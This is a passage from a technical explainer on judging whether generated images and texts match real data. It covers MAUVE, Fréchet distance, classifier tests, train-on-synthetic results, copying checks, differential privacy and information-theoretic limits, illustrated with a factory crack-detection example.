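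The reference score, which compares real texts with each other, has to be computed on the same number of texts as the score that compares generated texts with real ones. Steigerwald and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model on GEMCo's counsellor messages and had it write replies in the real conversations. With about 162 replies in each set, the model's replies scored 0.742 against real ones, and real replies scored 0.818 against each other. An unadapted model scored 0.214. With all 325 replies in each set, the fine-tuned model's score rose to 0.907. Comparing that with 0.818 would misleadingly suggest that the model's replies resembled the real ones more than real replies resemble each other. When the real replies are split into two sets, each conversation also has to stay within one set, because messages from the same conversation resemble each other.

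The Fréchet distance also needs a reference. Bhat and colleagues divided one hospital-image collection into two halves and measured the distance between them. It ranged from 5.9 to 175.2 depending on the network, so a distance of 50 could be far too high with one network and implausibly low with another. They propose dividing every distance by this real-against-real distance, which greatly reduced the disagreement between networks but did not remove it. When they compared two generators of tissue images, one scored better with five of the six networks but not with the sixth.

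A looser standard is the distance between two real collections from different places. In Bhat and colleagues' data, tissue images from a second source were 7 to 17 times as far from one half of a collection as the other half was. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) tests whether synthetic scans are further from the real ones than a second real collection is. For a factory whose detector will work on one production line, the distance between two halves of its own photographs is the better standard.

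### What else changes a MAUVE score

*Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (2025) acknowledges that absolute MAUVE values vary with the implementation but describes the rankings as robust. It lists all its settings, including 1,000 texts per set and 100 groups. Other findings from 2025 and 2026 give reasons for more caution.

The score depends on the number of texts. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, followed the usual rule of one group for every ten texts and found that the score was still changing at 5,000 texts. Franca and Tong found that every generator scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024, while Steigerwald and colleagues saw scores rise with more texts. The number of groups may explain the difference. Steigerwald and colleagues always used 25, so adding texts only reduced the chance differences between the two collections'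 shares of texts in each group. Under the usual rule, more texts mean more and finer groups, which make the two collections look less alike.

The choice of embedding model also affects the score. Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026), in *ACTG-ARL*, scored one synthetic dataset with several embedding models, and the weaker models gave inflated scores. Some popular embedding models also cut texts off after 75 to 256 tokens, whereas the study's clinical notes average about 450. Kornhardt and colleagues replaced words near the beginning of texts with random ones, and MAUVE did not detect the change. The usual embedding comes from the model's state at the last token, which is insensitive to changes early in a text. Averaging over all tokens avoids this problem, but then the score falls nearly to zero when only 10% of the tokens are junk, and cannot distinguish moderate damage from severe damage.

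Length can affect the score more than content. When Steigerwald and colleagues split the real messages into a shorter and a longer half, the two halves scored only 0.060 against each other, so a generator that writes good but short messages would score badly. GEMCo-B's low score barely changed when they chose real messages of matching lengths (0.196 versus 0.195), so it reflected a difference in how people wrote rather than in length.

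### Training a classifier to tell them apart

Another test trains a classifier to separate real examples from generated ones and scores it on examples it has not seen. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no difference. For equal numbers of real and generated examples,

$$\text{best accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{TV}}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\int |p(x) - q(x)|\,dx,$$

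where $p$ is the real distribution and $q$ the generator's. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one kind of example. An accuracy of 80% means that TV is at least 0.6, so there is some kind of image that one source produces 60 percentage points more often than the other. For the two invented generators, the best possible accuracy is 58.5% for the one that lost variety and 56.0% for the shifted one.

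A trained classifier only gives a lower limit on how much the generated and original data differ, because a better one might find differences that it missed. High accuracy may also come from something trivial, such as a watermark or the way the generator compresses its files, which could push accuracy close to 100% even if the cracks themselves are perfect. Such a trace still matters if only one class contains generated images, because a student model could learn from it too. It is worth checking which parts of the image the classifier used before rejecting the generator.

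The factory has too few images of real cracks to run this test well. With 50 real and 50 generated images in the test, the measured accuracy is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and no real images are left for training. Testing on 1,000 generated images and 50 real ones doesn't solve the problem, because a classifier that labels every image "generated" would be right 95% of the time.

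### Train on synthetic, test on real

The most direct test of usefulness is to train the student model $f$ on generated examples only and score it on $n$ real ones that neither the student nor the generator has seen:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

This test compares a student model trained on generated data with the same model trained on real data. It is the only test described here that takes the labels into account, so it can detect wrong labels. But it only shows whether the data suit one student and one task. For example, generated tiles with the wrong glaze might work well for training a crack detector but poorly for training a model to classify glazes.

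The performance of a student model trained on generated data can contradict other measures of how well the data match the original. Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues (2025), in *SynthTextEval*, fine-tuned a language model on European court cases and generated two synthetic sets, one with a privacy method that adds noise during training and one without. The set made with the privacy method had a much better MAUVE score, at 0.831 against 0.485, and real test cases scored 0.941. The Fréchet distance was nearly the same for both sets (0.790 and 0.797, with 0.788 for real cases). But a student model trained to predict which country a case came from had an F1 score of 0.54 with the set made with the privacy method and 0.96 with the other. Accuracy showed little of this difference, at 0.95 against 0.99.

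The other measures ignore labels. Swapping "cracked" and "intact" on every generated tile would not change the FID. Pooling the classes can also hide a failure in the rare one. Suppose 1% of tiles are cracked, and some feature has mean 0 for intact tiles and mean 3 for cracked ones, with standard deviation 1 for both. If the generator's cracked tiles have the same distribution as intact ones on this feature, the Fréchet distance is about 0.003 for the whole set and 9 for cracked tiles alone.

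Each measure should therefore be computed separately for each class. *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (2026) computes the Fréchet distance between real and synthetic examples of the positive class only, in three embeddings. But the class of most interest usually has the fewest real examples, so its score is the least reliable.

### Generators that copy

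The measures that compare inputs all give copies a perfect score. If a generator returned its 50 fine-tuning photographs unchanged, comparing its output with those same photographs would give a Fréchet distance of 0, full coverage and, in the equivalent case for text, a MAUVE of 1. No classifier could separate the output from the originals. Even a student model trained on the output would do as well as one trained on the 50 real photographs, because the training images would be the same. Yet the factory would have no new training data, and a hospital that published such output would be publishing its patients' scans.

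The first remedy is to compare the output with real data that the generator has never seen. The 50 copies then no longer get a perfect score, but the comparison still doesn't reveal the copying, because the copies score exactly as well as 50 real photographs would.

A nearest-neighbour check can detect copying. The factory could fine-tune on 25 photographs, hold back the other 25, and find the closest real photograph to each generated one. If the generator has learned what cracks look like in general, about half of those closest photographs should come from the held-back set. If nearly all come from the fine-tuning set and the distances are very small, the generator is copying. The check depends on the embedding as much as FID does, and a network that is sensitive to rotation may place a copy turned through 90 degrees far from its original.

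Bhat and colleagues use the Feature Likelihood Divergence, which includes a similar penalty. It places a small bell curve around each generated example, chooses the widths to fit the real training data, and then measures how probable held-out real data are under the sum of the curves. A generated example that coincides with a training example gets a very narrow curve, which adds almost nothing to the probability of anything else.

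Ponomareva and colleagues call it a dangerous misconception that synthetic data are private by nature, since a generator can reproduce records almost exactly. Neither check above can guarantee that it won't. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee, which applies to the training procedure and not to a particular batch of output. A randomised procedure $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

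$$P[\mathcal{M}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[\mathcal{M}(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

In words, adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. If a generator trained without a patient's scan would almost never produce a copy of it, one trained with the scan must also be unlikely to do so. The guarantee weakens as $\varepsilon$ grows, with a factor of 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and almost 3,000 at $\varepsilon = 8$. Training provides the guarantee by limiting how far each example can move the weights and adding random noise to every update.

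The noise makes the generated data less useful. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write scientific abstracts with requested attributes, such as the organism studied. Differential privacy lowered the share of requested attributes that the abstracts matched from 66% to 53%, so labels taken from those attributes would be wrong more often. In Ramesh and colleagues' tests on clinical notes, a student model that predicted diagnoses reached an F1 of 0.67 when trained on real notes, 0.61 on ordinary synthetic notes and 0.40 on synthetic notes generated with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 8$.

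The benefit at that setting was small. About 50.3% of the names and other personal details in the original court cases appeared in the ordinary synthetic cases, and 48.5% in the private ones. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the small collection of 1,268 cases. A detail that occurs in several cases also gets weaker protection, because the guarantee covers one record at a time.

With 50 photographs, each one is 2% of the data, so hiding its influence would take a lot of noise and leave little for the generator to learn. Hu and colleagues had about 29,000 abstracts and 240,000 clinical notes. Photographs of tiles contain nothing personal, so the factory can rely on held-back photographs and the nearest-neighbour check. A hospital with 50 scans of a rare disease cannot rely on these checks alone, because the scans are personal, and may do better to keep the generator and its images in-house.

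## Do the generated data match the original distribution?

A general image model working from a prompt has not learned the particular collection it should imitate, so some mismatch is likely. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* found that, for prompts containing only a class name, the mismatch grew as the models improved.

### Prompted image models

The researchers compared thirteen openly available generators released between 2022 and 2025. Each generator made 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, with a guidance strength of 2. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set of 100,000 images and tested it on real photographs of the same classes, then on new images from the same generator. The table gives each ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent. The versions marked "fast" generate an image in four steps instead of 50.

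| Training images | Released | Tested on photographs | Tested on the same generator's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5 | 51.6 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| SDXL Turbo (fast) | 2023 | 10.3 | 99.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9 | 94.6 |
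| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2 | 77.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo (fast) | 2024 | 15.0 | 97.6 |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1 | 97.3 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| FLUX.1 schnell (fast) | 2024 | 16.1 | 94.4 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The decline is uneven. Stable Diffusion 3.0 beat all three models from the year before, and three of the five lowest scores belong to fast versions. Still, no later model came within six points of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

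The student trained on Qwen-Image's pictures classified new Qwen pictures almost perfectly, so failed training does not explain its very low score on photographs. In the reverse test, a classifier trained on photographs recognised most generated images. Newer models typically place the object in the middle of the frame, against a blurred or plain background. Each generated goldfish may be believable, but a set of 500 leaves out most of the ways goldfish appear in photographs.

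Density and coverage, measured on CLIP embeddings, fit this account. Students did best where coverage was high and density low. Many of the poor generators had high density, as the factory's thousand copies of one dramatic crack would. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored low on both, which suggests their images had moved away from the real ones instead of clustering among them. The study plots these values but doesn't list them, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

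The researchers then looked for faults in the images by removing one kind of information at a time. They trained classifiers on depth maps of the images, which keep shapes but discard colour and texture. They also trained BagNet, a classifier that sees only patches of 9 × 9 pixels and so can use texture but not overall shape. Generated images were a much better substitute for real ones with depth maps than with BagNet. Filtering gave a similar result, with generated images matching real ones well in coarse shading but badly in fine detail.

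Some fine detail disappears before the generator produces an image. Many image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, and a separate network, called an autoencoder, compresses and restores the picture. The researchers passed real photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained on the output. Accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%, but with images filtered to leave only fine detail, it fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. The autoencoders of SDXL and FLUX did no better.

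The autoencoder may lose hairline cracks because they are fine detail. Fine-tuning would not restore them, because LoRA adapters of the kind DataDream uses leave the autoencoder unchanged. The factory can easily check for this by passing its 50 photographs through the autoencoder and seeing whether the cracks are still visible.

Longer prompts helped with variety. The researchers had GPT-4.1 nano describe each real training image in two or three sentences and used the descriptions as prompts. Coverage rose and students improved, most of all for the generators that had done worst with class names. The paper is inconsistent about whether density rose or fell. Texture and fine detail barely changed. But because the descriptions came from the real images, they supplied much of the variety the generator lacked. The method also needs many descriptions, since the newer models lost more when 100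 descriptions per class were used for 500 images. The factory could write only 50 descriptions of its cracks.

### Do the newest models come closer?

*GenSyn10* (Khan, Anwar and Hassan, 2026) used three image generators from late 2025: FLUX.2 dev, HunyuanImage 3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. The target was CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels square in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. A template combined subtypes, settings, camera angles and lighting into more than 100,000 possible prompts per class. The team generated 60,000 images at 512 pixels and shrank them to CIFAR-10's resolution.

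Even with varied prompts, the generated images did not closely match the real set. The FID was 35.17. Precision was 0.244 and recall was 0.263, so only about a quarter of the generated images fell near real ones, and about a quarter of the real images fell near generated ones. Khan and colleagues attribute this to smoother textures.

The generated images still represented their classes well. Seventeen classifiers already adapted to CIFAR-10 scored between 74.3% and 96.9% on them, compared with 81.7% to 98.8% on real images. But when Khan and colleagues fine-tuned the same classifiers on the generated images, accuracy on real photographs usually fell, in one case from 93.7% to 52.0%. Fine-tuning on another 50,000 images from the real distribution would hardly have caused such a drop. The effect varied by classifier, and one vision transformer lost no accuracy (95.0% before and 95.1% after).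 The team trained no classifier on generated images alone, so these results are not directly comparable with those in the table above.

### Generators trained on the collection itself

A generator can also be trained only on the target collection, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the closed-set case in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*. They trained diffusion models from scratch on CIFAR-10, BloodMNIST (microscope images of eight types of blood cell) and 100 ImageNet classes, then added the generated images to the real images each model had been trained on.

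A detector trained to separate real from generated CIFAR-10 images was right more than 98% of the time. The best possible accuracy depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions, which must therefore be at least 0.96 out of a maximum of 1, so they barely overlap. Yet the real and generated images largely coincided when Wang and colleagues plotted the internal features of an ordinary classifier trained on real images to name the ten classes.

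Both results can hold because the features contain less information than the images. For any function $f$ that turns an image into features,

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(f(p), f(q)\big) \le \mathrm{TV}(p, q),$$

where $f(p)$ and $f(q)$ are the distributions of the features. Processing can hide a difference but never create one. A faint pattern in otherwise perfect generated tiles, for example, would give them away to a detector and change nothing for a crack classifier that ignored it.

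The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from a two-dimensional plot, which cannot show how much the features differ. The classifier had also trained only on real images, where the pattern was not useful. A student trained on generated images may rely on such patterns, and Qwen-Image's student shows how much the two cases can differ.

### How many generated images equal one real image?

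Wang and colleagues measured accuracy with different numbers of real and generated images added to a base set of $n$ real ones, and fitted a formula to the results. For the closed-set CIFAR-10 generator,

$$\frac{n_{\text{generated}}}{n} \approx 0.88^{\,n/5000}\Big(2.53^{\,n_{\text{real}}/n} - 1\Big),$$

where $n_{\text{generated}}$ is the number of generated images that raises accuracy as much as $n_{\text{real}}$ extra real ones. The formula fits poorly in places. The table takes the case where the real set doubles, so that $n_{\text{real}} = n$, and compares the formula with the measured accuracies, interpolating between the amounts that the team tested.

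| Dataset | Real images at the start | Generated per real, by formula | Generated per real, from the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| BloodMNIST | 1,200 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| BloodMNIST | 6,000 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 6,500 | 36 | more than 10 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 26,000 | 33 | more than 5 |

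A value below 1 would mean that a generated image helps more than a real one, which the measurements contradict. For the two simpler datasets, it takes about two generated images to match one real image, and only for the first doubling. Adding 10,000 real images to an initial 5,000 from CIFAR-10 raised accuracy to 87.3%, while adding 25,000 generated images raised it to 86.2%. The BloodMNIST result also slightly overstates how useful the generated images are, because the dataset's classes are unbalanced and the team added equal numbers of generated images to each class but kept the imbalance when adding real ones.

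The ImageNet generator did far worse. Adding 65,000 generated images to 6,500 real ones raised accuracy from 26.1% to 36.6%, while adding 3,250 more real images raised it to 37.1%. The generated images also varied less than real ones. Their features, measured with a separate ImageNet classifier, had a spread of 1.17 within a class, compared with 2.09 for real images. Wang and colleagues sampled at a guidance strength of 4, which reduces variety, so the generator itself may be only partly responsible for the low variety.

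Training on the target collection gave a closer match than prompting a general model on some datasets but not others. On CIFAR-10, the closed-set images had an FID of 8.33, against 27.15 for images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and made better training data except when the base set was very small. On the ImageNet classes, Stable Diffusion 3 with varied captions had the lower FID (17.02 against 27.78) and produced much better students. A general model is trained on millions of photographs of everyday things, and 130,000 images are apparently too few to make up for that. Prompting did worse on blood cells, where Stable Diffusion 3 was asked for named types of white blood cell and produced pictures that looked nothing like the microscope images.

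The smallest CIFAR-10 set, with 50 images per class, is closest to the factory's situation. Some of the cats and dogs its generator produced were almost unrecognisable. Even so, adding 2,500 generated images raised accuracy from 33.2% to 44.6%, while adding 1,000 real images raised it to 48.8%.

### Generators fine-tuned on a few photographs

Fine-tuning an existing generator on a handful of examples should bring its output closer to them, but there is little published evidence of how much. For *LoFT*, Kim and colleagues computed a separate FID for each ImageNet class. It was generally lower for LoFT and DataDream, both fine-tuned on 16 photographs per class, than for the same Stable Diffusion model without fine-tuning, prompted with class names or captions. The paper shows these results only as a scatter plot, with no averages.

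The team also computed the distances from only 50 generated images per class, whereas Bhat and colleagues used 25,000 per side. A covariance matrix estimated from $N$ images varies in at most $N - 1$ directions, so 50 images cover at most 49 of Inception-v3's 2,048 feature dimensions.

*ChimeraLoRA* used even fewer real images, comparing 500 generated images per class with four real ones using CLIP embeddings. The distance was 0.23 for DataDream, 0.22 for LoFT and 0.20 for ChimeraLoRA. The paper reports no distance for the generator before fine-tuning, so these results don't show how much fine-tuning changed it.

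The generators had trained on the four reference photographs, so equal numbers of copies of each would score a perfect 0. The score can also penalise variety. Four photographs vary in at most three directions, and the Fréchet formula adds any variation of the generated images outside those directions to the distance in full, even if real photographs would vary in the same way. A lower score therefore means that the images are closer to these four photographs, and may mean that they are less varied.

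The team also measured coverage on ten classes of textures and found that about 93% of the real images, or about 37 of 40, had a generated one nearby. The generators had trained on all 40. A different problem is that generated images can be more typical of a class than real ones. On the CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its class name, real photographs scored 29.48 and all three generators scored higher, up to 30.31.

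Student accuracy shows more clearly what fine-tuning changed. LoFT trained CLIP students only on generated images, 500 per class, and tested them on real ones. DataDream and LoFT fine-tuned on 16 photographs per class. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Source of the training images | Satellite | Aircraft | Cars | Pets | Food | Average of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP as released) | 47.6 | 24.7 | 65.2 | 89.2 | 86.1 | 64.9 |
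| Class name as prompt | 46.2 | 26.5 | 74.1 | 92.5 | 85.1 | 67.9 |
| Captions of the 16 photographs as prompts | 46.6 | 26.6 | 74.4 | 92.9 | 85.4 | 70.2 |
| DataDream | 84.1 | 61.4 | 90.5 | 93.5 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| LoFT | 86.8 | 66.1 | 89.3 | 93.2 | 86.0 | 84.7 |

On pets and food, fine-tuning the generator made almost no difference, because the general model could already draw them. On satellite images and aircraft, the student learned practically nothing from the prompted images, and fine-tuning added 35 to 41 points. A class name such as "DHC-8-100" gives a general model little information about what to draw, and a fired tile from one particular kiln is probably a similar case.

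Judged by a separate ImageNet classifier, images from the fine-tuning methods DataDream and LoFT were easier to recognise than prompted images but on the whole less diverse.

### Resampling text to fit the real distribution

Language models seldom reproduce real users' typing errors and unfinished sentences, and they get the proportions of topics and styles wrong. Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching*, try to correct the proportions after generation.

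Their method, SynAlign, begins by picking real texts as examples for the prompt, each time choosing from the region least like those already used. The language model lists the attributes of these examples, such as the product and the writing style, and writes new texts with the same attributes. SynAlign then gives each new text a weight $w_j$ and draws the final set according to the weights, which it chooses to minimise

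$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\bigg(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta\cdot e_i \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\,\theta\cdot e'_j\bigg)^2.$$

Here $e_i$ are the embeddings of the $N$ real texts, $e'_j$ those of the $M$ generated ones, and $\theta$ is a random direction in the embedding space.

Ren and colleagues describe this as minimising MMD, but it is a weak version because each term compares only two averages. If half the real texts had a value of −1 on some feature and half had +1, a generated set in which every text had 0 would score zero, a perfect match. Resampling by weight also cannot add anything missing from the generated texts, so if none of them contains a typing error, the resampled set will not either.

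The team measured the match using the Wasserstein distance between embeddings, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. They compared their method with a simple prompt that names the class and with AttrPrompt, which varies a list of attributes.

| Generated texts | Film reviews (SST-2) | News (AG News) | Product reviews (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.1924 | 0.0468 | 0.0933 |
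| AttrPrompt | 0.0366 | 0.0913 | 0.1640 |
| SynAlign, random selection | 0.0082 | 0.0647 | 0.1209 |
| SynAlign, weighted selection | 0.0077 | 0.0516 | 0.1068 |

Weighting reduced the distance by 6% on film reviews, 20% on news and 12% on product reviews. Ren and colleagues write that it gives the best alignment throughout, but the simple prompt came closer to the real texts on news and product reviews. They don't report the distance between two halves of the real data, which would show how low the distance could go. The paper also reports distances for different numbers of random directions, about 0.105 for film reviews and 0.007 for news, but does not reconcile them with the figures above.

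The texts that matched the original distribution more closely did not make better training data. A BERT student trained on the real news texts alone reached 92.9%. Adding texts from the simple prompt raised this to 94.0%, and adding SynAlign's weighted selection raised it to 94.8%. On product reviews, the three scores were 82.0%, 82.7% and 83.8%.

### Base and instruction-tuned language models

Generated text loses some of its variety because of how developers train language models. A base model has learned only to continue text, whereas an instruction-tuned model was trained further to answer requests, which makes its output tidier and more uniform. In *Think Less, Label Better*, Shi, Macdonald and colleagues (2025) compared the two for generating questions and answers about power supply faults in mobile networks for Ericsson, the telecommunications company.

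The researchers wrote 50 seed questions by hand. Language models drafted the answers, and experts checked and corrected them. For each of 41 topics, the program retrieved relevant passages from technical documents and prompted a model with three of the seed examples. One version used a base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and another used an instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-8B. In a hybrid version, the base model wrote a draft and the instruction-tuned model rewrote it. Filters then removed questions that the documents could not answer and answers that the documents did not support.

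| | Base | Instruction-tuned | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between questions | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Pairs generated | 386 | 394 | 813 |
| Pairs that passed the filters | 13 (3.4%) | 303 (76.9%) | 273 (33.6%) |
| Times a judge failed to spot the generated entry | 69% | 86% | 75% |

The instruction-tuned model's questions resembled one another most, while the base model's were varied but nearly all unusable. Real questions about power faults also resemble one another, so it is better to compare the generated questions with the 50 seed questions than to aim for low similarity. Similarities among the hybrid's questions followed a similar pattern to those among the seed questions, but were slightly lower.

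The last row shows how often a larger language model, acting as the judge, failed to pick out one generated entry from among three real ones. Shi and colleagues treat a higher failure rate as better. But a judge that guessed would fail 75% of the time, so a perfect match would produce 75%, which is the hybrid's rate. The judge failed 86% of the time with the instruction-tuned entries, so it picked them out less often than chance. These entries therefore did differ from the real ones, probably by having more of the features the judge treats as signs of a real entry.

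These failure rates ranked in the same order on a second dataset, drawn from telecommunications standards, at 67%, 88% and 74%. The judge and the generators used the same small pool of seed examples, so an entry that copied a seed would also have passed as real.

### What "match" can mean in each case

Single images of familiar things from a prompted model match real photographs well enough that a classifier trained on photographs will usually recognise them, but the whole set does not match because it lacks the variety and fine texture of real photographs. If the generator was trained on a large, simple collection such as CIFAR-10, one can say that its images match the originals in the features that separate the classes, even though a detector can easily tell them from real ones.

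The distances measured after few-shot fine-tuning show only how closely the generated images match the 4 or 16 photographs that the generator saw. For text, SynAlign's weights bring the average embedding of the generated data closer to that of the real data. The test of the telecommunications hybrid shows instead that a particular judge could not distinguish its entries from a small set of real ones.

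The factory is in the few-shot case, and its 50 photographs limit what it can claim about how well the generated images match the original distribution. If 2% of the kiln's cracks are of some unusual kind, the chance that none of the photographs shows one is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. In that case, comparing generated images with the photographs won't reveal that a generator never draws that kind of crack.

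## Must the data match for training to work, and how much should be added?

A student model can improve when trained on generated data that differ visibly from the real data. How much the data can differ depends partly on where the improvement comes from, because a generator fine-tuned on 50 photographs of cracks from one kiln was trained on no other examples of that kiln's cracks.

### Where a gain can come from

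The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, sets a limit. Let $T$ be the truth about the domain, such as which cracks the kiln produces and how often. Let $D$ be the real examples and $Z$ the trained student. Mutual information, $I(T;Z)$, measures how much knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. If everything in the student comes from $D$ and random numbers, then

$$I(T;Z) \le I(T;D).$$

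Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information that $D$ and $Z$ carry together splits in two ways,

$$I(T;D) + I(T;Z \mid D) = I(T;Z) + I(T;D \mid Z).$$

Given $D$, $Z$ provides no further information about $T$, so the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. This is true no matter how many images a generator produces between $D$ and $Z$.

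*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi, 2026) proves a similar result for estimating an unknown quantity. Suppose crack lengths vary with a standard deviation of 10 mm. The average of 50 real cracks is then uncertain by $10/\sqrt{50} \approx 1.4$ mm. If the factory adds 1,000 lengths from a generator fitted to those 50, the usual formula gives $10/\sqrt{1050} \approx 0.3$ mm. That figure is too small, because the generated lengths centre on the average of the same 50 cracks and repeat its error.

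Pretraining changes the calculation. FLUX or Stable Diffusion has trained on a huge collection of pictures, so the student can draw on a second source $S$, and the limit becomes

$$I(T;Z) \le I(T;D) + I(T;S \mid D).$$

The extra term is the information about the domain that $S$ contains and the 50 photographs do not. Pretraining may teach the model how cracks branch or how light falls on glaze, but it can hardly teach it how often this kiln cracks a tile at the corner. An inspector who rejects bad images also adds information, as does a separate program that checks labels reliably.

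If the information comes from pretraining, the original images might be a better source than a generator trained on them. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its training set, LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images. They fine-tuned a CLIP model either on generated images or on real ones retrieved from LAION-2B by class name. On aircraft, 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. Retrieved images matched or beat generated ones on all five datasets tested.

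Retrieval requires access to the collection, which the makers of commercial generators rarely give. The collection must also contain the subject, and the web has few photographs of a particular factory's tiles. Geng and colleagues cite one exception, a medical study, which is the case closest to a narrow domain. In that study, images from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model trained a better classifier than medical images retrieved from LAION.

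### Using the same information better

The inequality limits the best possible student, and a student trained on 50 examples is a long way from that. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, study a simple classifier that estimates the centre of each of two classes from $N$ examples per class and assigns a new point to the nearer centre. With $d$ features and a separation $S$ between the classes, its error is approximately

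$$\mathcal{Q}\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{d}{2S}\right) + \frac{d}{4SN^2}}}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{Q}(a)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve exceeds $a$. With $S = 4$, $N = 25$ and 1,000 features, the error is 21%. Reducing the data to 100 features while keeping the separation lowers the error to 5.4%, although the reduction adds no information about any point's class. A classifier that knew the true centres would make 2.3% errors. The reduction does need outside help, because the program has to learn which directions to keep, and Turgeman and Tirer's method learns them from many unlabelled examples.

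Generated images can help in a similar way by acting as a regulariser, something that keeps a model from fitting its few examples too closely. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) describes the gain as lower variance in exchange for higher bias, since the student depends less on the accidents of the real sample and more on the generator's mistakes. Generating more samples reduces only part of the student's error, because the rest is determined by the generator.

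### A guarantee when the generator covers the real data

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, ask when a student model trained only on generated data is guaranteed to do well on real data. They consider two classes and assume that real and generated data follow the same labelling rule, so their analysis does not cover wrong labels. The key quantity is the density ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, the probability of an input in the real distribution divided by its probability under the generator. Weighting each generated example by this ratio corrects for inputs that the generator produces too often or too rarely.

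Suppose a rare type of crack makes up 20% of real cases and 2% of generated ones. Its weight is $0.20/0.02 = 10$, and the weight of everything else is $0.80/0.98 \approx 0.82$. A student model that misclassifies 30% of the rare type and 1% of the rest has an error rate of 1.6% on generated data and 6.8% on real data.

If no weight exceeds $W$, the proof leads to

$$\text{excess error on real data} \le \sqrt{2WK}.$$

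The excess error is the student's error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. $K$ is the average gap, on generated inputs, between the student's probabilities and the true ones, measured by the KL divergence used in MAUVE. If $K$ is 0.005, the limit on excess error is 10 percentage points when $W = 1$ and 32 points when $W = 10$.

More generated data can compensate, but slowly. The part of $K$ that comes from a limited sample shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples, so offsetting a weight of 10 within this bound takes up to 100 times as many images. Extra images don't reduce another part, which depends on the type of student. If the factory knows the true proportions, it can give each generated image of the rare type a weight of 10. But 1,000 generated images would still include only 20 of that type, and the weighted set would be equivalent to about 377 equally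 weighted images by a standard formula.

When the generator never produces the rare type, the weight is infinite and the guarantee fails. The generated data then don't constrain the student's answers for that type. Odunlami and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited generated data, a sufficiently flexible student can be wrong on nearly everything the generator misses while being almost perfect on everything it makes.

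The two distributions can be very close in Wasserstein distance even when they have no images in common. If a camera records only even brightness values and a generator produces only odd ones, the pictures look identical, but no real picture appears among the generated ones. A student could in principle learn to answer correctly for odd values and wrongly for even ones.

A student whose output changes gradually cannot do that. Let $f(x)$ be its log-odds for "cracked", which are positive when it favours that label, and $f^*(x)$ the true log-odds. Let $L_f$ and $L^*$ be the fastest rates at which the two can change with distance. Each generated example that the student classifies as the best possible classifier would then protects a surrounding ball of radius

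$$r(x) = \min\left\{\frac{|f(x)|}{L_f},\; \frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\}.$$

With $f = 3$, $L_f = 2$, $f^* = 2$ and $L^* = 4$, the radius is 0.5, and the student also gives the best label to every real image within that distance. Its excess error is at most the probability that a real image falls outside all the balls. This bound is hard to use for photographs because nobody knows $f^*$, and because the distance compares pixels, so two pictures of the same crack in different places are far apart. Making the student smoother enlarges the balls but may stop it from separating similar-looking classes.

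### Unrealistic images can work

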